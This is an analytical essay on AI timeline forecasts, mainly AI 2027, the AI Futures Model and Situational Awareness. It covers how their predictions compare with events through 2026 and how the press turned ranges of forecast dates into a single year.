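Kokotajlo's median inputs were 2, 5 months and 20. With these values, the wait is 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts an AC in May 2028. Each of the other rows below changes one input.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
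| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |

The threshold makes little difference here, which is an improvement on the time horizon. Today's uplift matters much more, and estimates of it differ. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey inside Anthropic in April gave an average of 4. Greenblatt's private estimate, for AI research labour in general, was 1.7.

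The doubling time is based on two Anthropic surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, uplift minus one doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. But the earlier survey gives a median for 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the later one gives a geometric mean, so the rise may partly reflect who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers. The authors argue that employees' optimism cancels out as long as it stays constant, but that argument doesn't address these differences between the surveys.

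A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised the more basic objection that a company still needs its programmers however much AI speeds them up, while an AC has to work without any. The reply was that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable sign of how much human work remains. That seems right for most of the transition, but the last few tasks that only people can do might hold a company back for a long time without showing up in the uplift trend.

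For revenue, the group found that the leading AI company's annual sales had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. It extended that trend to the sales it expected of a company that had just built an AC. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implied tenfold sales growth a year, but the authors lowered this to between five- and sevenfold because they expected growth to slow. Other readers distrusted this method most, because a company can sell more without improving its AI, and competition can hold down prices while AI improves. The AI Futures Project had conceded much of this, noting that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

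| Forecaster | Median for AC, December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |

Kokotajlo's date is earlier than the simple formula gives because uplift accelerates in the full model as AC approaches. He moved it one more month earlier because events were following the scenario at about 75% of its pace, up from the 65% reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60% to allow for factors it left out. Some of that month's modelling changes pushed dates later. The group began simulating the training run a company needs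 before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which slowed takeoff, and corrected an approximation that had made the model's AC date too early.

Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, but he did not become more confident in 2027. The reader who quoted his AGI forecast noticed that his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028 and that his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Four more months had passed without AGI, and he had also narrowed his forecast, which lowers the probability of both early and late dates.

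He narrowed it because uplift, revenue and time horizon had all given nearly the same date for AC, he said "independently". They are less independent than that, because the same person chose the inputs for all three, and all three share the model's assumptions about computing power, staff and the effect of AI on research. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote that its forecasters might have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen those of the simple uplift model.

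### Responsive, fragile or both?

The delay in 2025 mainly showed that the forecast was fragile. It moved by years when its authors corrected how it treated research effort, so it was never precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2030. Lifland had partly expected this when he set his own date later than his models' dates, and in December he still allowed for further mistakes, though fewer of them.

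The move back to earlier dates in 2026 looks more like a response to evidence. Kokotajlo had said beforehand what would change his forecast, and the slowdown he expected didn't happen. He had also written in December that private information pushed him towards earlier dates, and that he would probably move that way within one to three months. That was slightly odd, because a forecaster's probability today should already equal the average of the probabilities he expects to hold later. If he expects to move in one direction, he has reason to move at once, so part of the April revision may have been overdue.

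A separate check suggests that the model's complexity wasn't the problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) strips out much of the detail and finds the AI Futures Model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications". But the simpler model's date still depends heavily on the rate of diminishing returns and on how quickly rising effective compute automates real tasks. METR named the second of these as one of the two main uncertainties, along with the measurement of algorithmic progress. Simplifying the model can't resolve either uncertainty, and such modelling choices can move the date by years, as Kokotajlo's five-year jump from one change of curve shows.

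The swings also look worse when a forecaster admitted less uncertainty. Lifland's AC median moved by about two years between December and August, well inside his interval of 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount, but his interval ended up only 39 months wide. That soon looked too narrow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from METR's estimates in November.

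## How closely have events followed the scenario and the essay?

Events have unfolded in roughly the order *AI 2027* predicted, at about three-quarters of the speed. The trends in computing and algorithms that Aschenbrenner projected have also held up well, but his political forecasts mostly haven't. The boldest claims in both texts are about 2027 and later, so a good record so far is only modest evidence for either text.

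### Measuring the pace

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means events were on schedule. If the scenario takes six months to reach some level and reality takes nine, the multiplier is 6/9, or about 0.67. Overall, they found that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the results for individual predictions varied widely.

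| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times GPT-4's | Probably not much larger than GPT-4.5's, from early 2025 |
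| 80% time horizon | A typical model run with a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 | 1.04 times as fast |

The time-horizon result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Measured against the mistaken curve that the scenario's readers saw in April 2025, the multiplier was only 0.66.

The overall figure also depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. The plain average of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which lowered their own forecast's score to between 58% and 66%. Their reasoning seems right: the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI, so computing power shouldn't dominate the score.

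A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project put it at roughly 70% to 90%. These figures are not strictly comparable with February's because by August the group had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise came from faster progress. By then, the group's biggest numerical error was in its prediction about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the group was using.

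### From a pace to a date

If reality moves at p times the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places m months after its publication in April 2025 will happen m/p months after publication. The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication.

| Pace | Takeoff starts after | Date | Takeoff ends after | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
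| 100% | 21 months | January 2027 | 33 months | End of 2027 |
| 90% | 23 months | March 2027 | 37 months | April 2028 |
| 84% | 25 months | May 2027 | 39 months | July 2028 |
| 75% | 28 months | August 2027 | 44 months | December 2028 |
| 65% | 32 months | December 2027 | 51 months | June 2029 |
| 58% | 36 months | April 2028 | 57 months | December 2029 |

If progress continued at the headline figure of 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Using a different average would move its start by seven months, from December to May.

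Lifland and Kokotajlo expected takeoff to come later than this simple division implies. They thought progress without AI's help in research would slow, because companies could not keep expanding their training runs and research staff at the recent rate. When they added that slowdown to the AI Futures Model, which does count AI's help with software research, takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

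By August, AI Futures Project had calculated that progress at a steady 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an automated coder (AC) in mid-2027, and that 60% would bring one in early 2028. The superhuman coder (SC) is a harder milestone, which the scenario places in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would arrive in late October 2027, later than in the scenario but well before the 2030 median that Lifland gave for SC when the scenario came out.

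All these dates assume that one multiplier applies throughout, but a pace measured over nine months of ordinary trends may not hold in the scenario's 2027, when AI speeds up its own development.

The time horizon was on the scenario's schedule at the end of 2025, but staying on schedule will be harder because the scenario's curve steepens sharply during 2026. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog quoted the group's checkpoint for the end of 2026, an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd thought that a forecast of six hours by then was on track. Six hours is more than four doublings short of 120. However, METR has since measured an acceleration at Anthropic.

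### Research speed-up and revenue

One critic of the February grading thought the 65% gave too favourable an impression because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. In the critic's view, the scenario depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The grade on that measure was only 17%.

The critic took this to mean that the speed-up had reached 17% of its predicted level. Lifland replied that the figure described the pace of change, and that it was low mainly because he and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in April 2025. The critic then corrected the article.

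An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the scenario had AI making research 12% faster in April 2025 and 24% faster by December, while the true figures were 7% and 14%. The speedup doubled, as predicted, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 12%, it rose by only 2 percentage points instead of 12, a sixth of the predicted rise. Progress in this example is about six months behind schedule but continuing at the predicted rate, which is a much smaller problem than progress at a sixth of that rate.

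AI Futures Project's defence is therefore reasonable, but the prediction was still partly wrong, because the starting level was part of the forecast. The data are also poor. AI Futures Project said it wished it had better estimates, and noted that METR's study of AI tools slowing programmers down had not come out when it wrote the scenario. One reader pointed out that individual reports in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 gave speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%.

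Kokotajlo's other reply was about revenue, which he considered fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The critic had cited a grade of 80% for revenue, but that figure averaged revenue with company valuations, and revenue alone was ahead of the scenario. The lead has since grown. In the scenario, the largest AI company is earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

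The critic accepted that these sums were extraordinary for such a young technology, but argued that they were low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggested. If AI could do days of skilled work unaided, businesses should be paying far more for it. The gap might come from slow adoption or from weaknesses that benchmarks miss, and revenue figures can't show which. They show that the models are useful, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose good experiments, the ability the scenario needs next.

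### Checks by other people

An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), looked at two benchmark predictions for August 2025 and concluded that progress was about a month behind the scenario. The first prediction was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer for everyday tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% on 29 September, and a system built on GPT-5 reached 70% a few days later. The second was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet 4.5 reached 82%.

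A month matters because the prediction was only about five months old. Commenters also disputed the scores. The 82% came from a method that runs many attempts in parallel and picks one. The same method gave Claude Opus 4.1 about 80% in August, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo used its ordinary score of 74.5%. One commenter calculated that, even with parallel attempts allowed, scores had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three. The OSWorld results came from a revised version of the test, on which one older model scored higher than before and another scored lower.

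For 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) covers 53 predictions, more than either of these reviews. By April it had classed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as "emerging", 4 as behind and 9 as not yet testable. It also reported that some dangers had come early. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 becomes that good at hacking.

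FutureSearch's forecasters had expected a superhuman coder (SC) years later than Lifland and Jurkovic did, and had thought the scenario far-fetched. A year later, they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality (FutureSearch, 2026).

The scenario has been wrong more often about politics and competition. Its leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the top American companies were within about two months of each other at the end of 2025. OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself for months, while readers of the February grading noticed that companies were releasing theirs almost at once. In August, AI Futures Project conceded that China had not merged its AI projects in mid-2026, contrary to the scenario. The group also doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached OpenBrain's level of security. The scenario was about right on the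 gap between the best Chinese and American models, predicting six months when the actual gap was seven.

People disagree about how much this evidence supports the chapters on 2027. One sceptic commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027* agreed with nearly everything the scenario predicted up to the end of 2026, and stopped agreeing only at the point where Agent-2 makes human researchers optional. Correct predictions for 2025 give someone with that view little reason to change their mind. The critic of the 65% figure argued similarly that forecasts of fast and slow AI progress barely differ until AGI is close. Lifland disagreed and expected useful evidence before then, but worried that people would fail to act on it because none of it would be decisive.

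### Grading Aschenbrenner's trends

*Situational Awareness* had computing power and algorithmic efficiency each growing by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year.

Computing power has kept up with the forecasts, at least in the size of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that the largest AI data centre of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, would have the computing power of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 100,000 for the leading data centres in mid-2024. That 14-fold increase is 1.15 orders of magnitude, or 0.46 to 0.57 a year over two to two and a half years. Aschenbrenner had expected clusters of about a million such chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's total AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May, which also fits his forecast of tens of millions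 of chips.

But his forecast was about the computation used to train a model, and a bigger data centre doesn't guarantee a bigger training run. If Lifland and Kokotajlo were right that no training run in 2025 used much more computation than GPT-4.5's, companies were using their new capacity for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. That is 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOMs), almost exactly the essay's rate for algorithmic progress. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the essay's rate came partly from earlier work by Epoch AI.

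Aschenbrenner's forecast that models would learn to think for longer came true within months, when OpenAI released o1. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) counts this among his best predictions because he described a kind of model that didn't yet exist. He also expected models to solve GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, within a generation or two. The best score rose from 60% at the time to 94% by May 2026.

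Agents took longer. In the autumn of 2025, *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) found that AI systems mostly failed at errands on the open internet. By mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written with a lot of help from Claude, rated the forecast that AI would outperform many college graduates as on track. Leading models scored about 83% on a benchmark of professional tasks and 80% on a hard coding benchmark.

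Aschenbrenner expected one big jump in ability from larger training runs and another from "unhobbling." But GPT-4.5, a much larger model, disappointed many people, while training models to reason brought a jump that *Retrospective Book Review* ranks at least as high as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The review asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if AI reached his 2027 level through unhobbling alone. His date would be right, but his argument from effective compute would deserve less of the credit and could not safely be extended beyond 2027.

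Grades can go out of date quickly, as happened with Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast. He expected AI sales to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leo do* (2026), another evaluation largely written by Claude, called this forecast his clearest miss because the best available figure was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July. If he meant a single company, sales were still below his forecast in September, when Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion.

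Aschenbrenner's clearest error so far is probably his claim that freely available models would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks it wrong, because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. A commenter replied that the gap was still large, and that investors clearly thought secrecy was worth paying for. Governments have not behaved as he expected either, and their decisions were harder to forecast than trends in computing and energy. Dubach notes that Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for AI, no companies had merged into a national project, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports instead of tightening them.

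### Claims that need more time

Aschenbrenner's central prediction in the essay was that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by the end of 2027, so nobody can grade it before then unless it comes true early. In June 2026 the two-year scorecard left it open because no AI had shown that it could carry out a whole research project alone. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematics problems. That certainly counts as original research, but it doesn't test whether AI can choose and run experiments.

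Several other claims have similar or later deadlines:

- By 2027 or 2028, companies will train models on clusters costing more than $100 billion, and AI agents will begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely.
- The American government will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- An intelligence explosion will begin between 2027 and 2029, with superintelligence soon after.

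His estimate that effective compute will grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude also runs to the end of 2027, and the trends behind it are continuing as he projected.

### Were other forecasters closer?

A forecast that runs about a third too fast may still be better than the alternatives. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

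| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
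| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He said that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he had often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He considered *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though it was too fast overall and its revenue figure was too low.

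Some forecasts were too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best model scored 81%. Their forecast for the leading companies' revenue was only about half the actual figure. The forecasts in Planned Obsolescence made the same two mistakes. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

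Small errors in company leaders' predictions could still matter a great deal for AGI. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was best to expect it in six to eighteen. He was describing short-range claims, and the ratio may not hold for longer ones. If it did, Anthropic's March 2025 prediction that powerful AI would arrive in about two years would be compatible with any date from early 2027 to early 2031.

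## How did the press turn a range of forecasts into one year?

*AI 2027* started the process by putting the year in its title. Kokotajlo told the New York Times in May 2025 that he expected 2028, but the headline on the interview still gave 2027. In January 2026, several newspapers treated 2027 as the old forecast of Kokotajlo's group and compared it with a date from the new AI Futures Model. They reported what looked like a seven-year delay, although Kokotajlo had moved his median by about two and a half years.

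### From "now to 2034" to "2027"

Some early coverage of Aschenbrenner's essays was careful. Axios headlined its June 2024 summary "AI from now to 2034", which matched the ten-year span of his subtitle, *The Decade Ahead*. Only two of its ten takeaways mentioned 2027. One kept his phrase "strikingly plausible", and the other quoted his unhedged prediction that by 2027 AI would look more like a coworker than a chatbot. Axios also reported his warning that a shortage of training data might slow everything down, and it put a question mark after superintelligence in 2030. It ended by noting that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor and that most experts did not think existing models would lead to AGI.

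Axios chose the milder of his two claims. The stronger one, "We are on course for AGI by 2027," is in the same chapter and would have made a more striking headline.

*AI 2027* was harder to report as a range because journalists could not name it without giving a date. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, faced the same difficulty in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten. In his one-paragraph summary, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, with no probabilities given. In the next paragraph, he asks whether the team really thinks things will move that fast and answers "Sort of no". Anyone cutting the post down to a few lines would naturally keep the summary and drop that qualification.

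The team also wanted attention. Alexander helped with publicity and joined Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast for the launch, hoping his own fame would get people to listen to Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that the response was larger than he had expected, at perhaps the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible.

The New York Times covered the launch in April 2025 under the headline "This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead", which did not mention 2027. Six weeks later, the paper published an interview with Kokotajlo headlined "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

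In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) told his audience that by 2027 "some kind of machine god may be with us". Kokotajlo, his guest, corrected the date almost as soon as they began discussing the forecast. He called the scenario a best guess with a lot of uncertainty, said events could move faster or slower, and added that at the time he thought 2028 more likely than 2027.

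Kokotajlo then declared the caveat "out of the way" and described what "we predict" for early 2027. For the rest of the conversation, both men mostly used the scenario's dates. Kokotajlo used "predict" for both the scenario's plot and his own beliefs, so listeners had to remember the one early caveat to tell them apart.

The headline still went well beyond the interview. Kokotajlo had just said that 2027 was probably too early. Even in the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence only at the end of 2027, and it takes over later, in one of the two endings.

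### The argument over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat slower than the scenario. He said the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and had since grown a bit longer. He now told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Many readers had not known about the original gap. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the episode first. It said the title had "suggested a clear takeaway" that AGI would exist by 2027 if trends continued. It also quoted the reaction of an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon: "bro what".

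Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had dismissed the scenario as fiction when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he described it as the story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and kills everyone soon afterwards. He concluded that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was". He also said that Kokotajlo now agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

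That last claim was roughly right, but only narrowly, because a median of around 2030 puts the chance of AGI this decade a little below one half. The rest does not follow. A few months later, Lifland told AXRP that he thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Like the headline writers, Marcus had reduced a range of dates to a single one. He then treated a later median as proof that the early dates were impossible.

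Marcus also repeated an older argument, that the future was vastly more likely to depart from the scenario than to match it. Its authors agreed, and the same is true of any story this detailed, but it has little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

The critics argued more convincingly that the authors should not have called the project *AI 2027* if their median forecasts were later than 2027. Kokotajlo replied that its purpose was to show what AGI arriving soon would look like. This defends the story well but the title less well, because the title doesn't indicate that "soon" was an assumption.

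He has since recalled that the team chose the name with the help of a survey. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post, his second was "Crunchtime 2027", and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He now thinks only the third would have been better, though its proposed web address also had 2027 in it. Others have objected that this title would also have been misleading, because the scenario has only a few paragraphs on what superintelligence is like and much more on how quickly AI gets there.

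One defender compared the choice of year to planning a project. The best estimate for the whole project may be six months, which allows for delays, while the individual steps add up to only four. A scenario written step by step tends to match the shorter estimate, because its author would have to invent each delay. This helps explain why a detailed scenario can give an earlier date than its authors' median forecasts. A simple remedy would be to print those medians beside the scenario.

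A second defence, that the title won't matter much in the end, concerns only the authors' reputation in 2028. If AI has transformed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the name against them, and if it hasn't, "AI 2029" would hardly have helped them. The defence doesn't help readers who saw the title in 2025 and took it for a forecast.

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added their clarifying note to the website's introduction. They confirmed that 2027 had been only their most likely year and described their medians as "somewhat longer", linking those two words to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms. The note doesn't give the medians, so the same phrase describes both Kokotajlo's 2028 and Lifland's 2031.

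*AI 2027* disclosed on the first day that its authors' median forecast was somewhat later than its story, but it did so in a footnote, where most people don't look. That original first footnote, quoted in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, said the story showed "something like our mode".

### Three errors in January 2026

The AI Futures Project released its new model on 31 December 2025. The Guardian covered it in early January, and other outlets followed with very similar stories. On 27 January the group published a correction, naming five outlets and sorting their mistakes into three kinds.

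| Error, according to AI Futures Project | Guardian | Independent | Inc | Daily Mirror | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident in 2027 | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Compared the old most likely year with a new median or median-input date | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |

Inc went furthest on the first. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI has just automated coding by then, and superintelligence is still eight months away. In one of the two endings, almost everyone dies in mid-2030. Sheridan also wrote that Kokotajlo "now" forecast superintelligence in 2034, so Inc probably deserved a mark in all three rows.

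The charge against the Guardian is less clear-cut. The Irish Examiner also ran its story, as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and that version explains that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. "Some" is an understatement, since even Kokotajlo's median was later, but a careful reader would not have concluded that the team was certain.

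The headline reported a delay in the destruction of humanity, but there was no new date to support that. According to the article beneath it, the new forecast "does not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity". The Daily Mirror's headline promised that an AI expert would reveal "exactly how long is left".

Comparing an old mode with a new median makes the forecast appear to have moved later even if the forecaster has changed nothing. Comparing the old median with the new mode would have been equally wrong and much less newsworthy. Kokotajlo's old median was 2028, and Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that the most likely year was "still around 2028, 2029", so a reporter using those two figures could have written that the forecast had barely moved.

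The third error came from the model's website, which opened with a single run that set every input to Lifland's median and gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. A label beside the graphs identified the settings as Lifland's, but reporters attributed the result to Kokotajlo, probably because he is better known, as Lifland suggested on the podcast AXRP. The date wasn't quite Lifland's view either, since he told the podcast that his own median for superintelligence was probably 2036.

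Some stories quoted Kokotajlo's post on X beside the 2034 date, which made the attribution look more solid than it was. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented the post as his explanation of the revision, although he had written it in November, more than a month before the model came out. The Independent included his "around 2030", but the Guardian's story, as the Irish Examiner printed it, ended the quotation just before those words. The story therefore omitted the only number in the post, and the only one it could have printed that was Kokotajlo's own.

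### How much of the delay was real

| What changed | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay as reported, for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |

The reported seven-year delay has three parts, if a year given without a month is taken to mean the middle of that year, as AI Futures Project did for its own graph. Moving from the old most likely year to Kokotajlo's old median accounts for one year. His actual change of mind accounts for about two and a half years, only about a third of the reported delay. The remaining three and a half come from replacing his new AGI median with the website's default date for superintelligence, a harder milestone calculated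 from someone else's inputs.

The Guardian was a little more accurate about automated coding, which its story moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (AC) was late 2029 and Lifland's was 2032, so the new date fit only Lifland's forecast. The Washington Post also compared the scenario's 2027 with the "around 2030" in Kokotajlo's post. That gives a delay of three years, but his median had moved by two, from 2028 to 2030.

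The Independent reported "about a three-year delay" and a revised date of 2034 in the same sentence, without explaining why 2034 was seven years after 2027. The three-year figure probably came from the group's announcement that its new model gave dates three to five years later than the old one. That was a fair comparison of the two models, at least for a superhuman coder, but it didn't describe how far Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The group had given reporters both kinds of figure within a few weeks.

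The story lost more of its detail in trade publications. eWeek's *Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity’s End* (2026) reported on 7 January that, according to Kokotajlo, 2027 had been "only a central estimate". The writer evidently meant this as a caveat, but a central estimate is normally something like a median, and Kokotajlo had been pointing out that the medians were later than 2027. On the same day, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave 2030 in its subheading as the new date for the doom scenario, the same year in which everyone dies in the original scenario.

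### Authors or reporters?

In its correction, AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode with median "wrong, but tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's settings and published a table that would have helped journalists four weeks earlier. For each forecast, the table gives the most likely year, the median and the single-run date in separate columns.

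The Irish Examiner's version of the Guardian story and the Independent's article both include Kokotajlo's statement that his team's timelines were longer than 2027 at publication. This showed that 2027 was the wrong starting point for measuring a delay. The right one, 2028, took a little more work to find, but Kokotajlo had given it in the New York Times interview and Alexander had given it in his launch post.

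Reporters and editors were responsible for the reported April 2027 apocalypse, for headlines about a date of destruction that the new forecast didn't contain, and for overlooking a label that identified the settings as Lifland's. They and the authors share the blame for the confusion of mode with median. Most newspaper readers have never needed the distinction, and the authors, who knew how important it was, had left it to a footnote and then to a link about histograms.

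The team chose the title, which probably mattered more than any single article. Lifland told AXRP that many people focused on the timing of AGI, more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the name. He had mixed feelings about this. Many readers came to think that AGI could arrive quickly, which was part of what the team wanted, but some fixed on 2027 exactly or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the median forecast. A date in the title helps persuade people that something could happen soon, but it is hard to keep that benefit while telling them not to treat the date as exact.

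One reader of the correction suggested that the group define its probability words, so that "likely", for example, would always mean the same range of percentages. That might have prevented the first error, the impression of confidence, but not the other two, because Kokotajlo's most likely year and his median were both correct descriptions of his forecast. The simplest safeguard would have been one sentence at the top of the scenario: "This story is set in 2027, but its lead author thinks AGI is more likely than not to come later."

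The group wrote to the contact address of each publication it had criticised to ask for corrections. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

### How long 2034 lasted

The 2034 date spread mainly in January 2026 and became more misleading in April, when AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again, this time to earlier dates. By August, Kokotajlo's AGI median was back in 2028. The group added a note to the top of its January correction directing readers to the April forecasts. The Independent's and Irish Examiner's stories have no such note, so readers who find them through a search engine still see 2034 given as the forecast.

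Even a careful source could be out of date. AXRP released its interview with Lifland on 3 August 2026, but he had recorded it before the April update. He gave Kokotajlo's AGI median as "more like 2030" and warned that recent progress would probably bring the dates forward. They had already moved forward by the time the interview came out, and by the end of August they had done so twice.

By July the group had a new scenario, *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. The year in the title is a goal, and anyone who reads it as an update to the forecast in *AI 2027* will wrongly conclude that the group now expects AGI thirteen years later. While the scenario was still in preparation, Lifland told AXRP that it would probably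 have AGI arriving in about 2030 without such intervention.

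## How have officials used the date?

Officials have seldom used the date. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but he didn't mention the year, and he expected AI to change the economy fairly slowly. At two House hearings later in 2025, witnesses from outside government brought up 2027, and no member of Congress repeated it. A federal commission had called for a national AGI programme in November 2024, five months before *AI 2027* came out.

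Cases like these don't show that Washington as a whole believes AGI will arrive by 2027. An official can read a text, cite it in support of a view, repeat its year, or act because of it, and none of these implies the others. For example, an official may read the scenario without believing it, or repeat the year after hearing it from a company.

| Case | Read a text? | Cited it? | Repeated 2027? | Acted? |
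|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, November 2024 | Its commissioners didn't say | Not in their interview about the proposal | Not in that interview | Recommended a national AGI programme |
| Vance, May 2025 | Yes, *AI 2027* | Only in passing, and not by name | No | Announced nothing |
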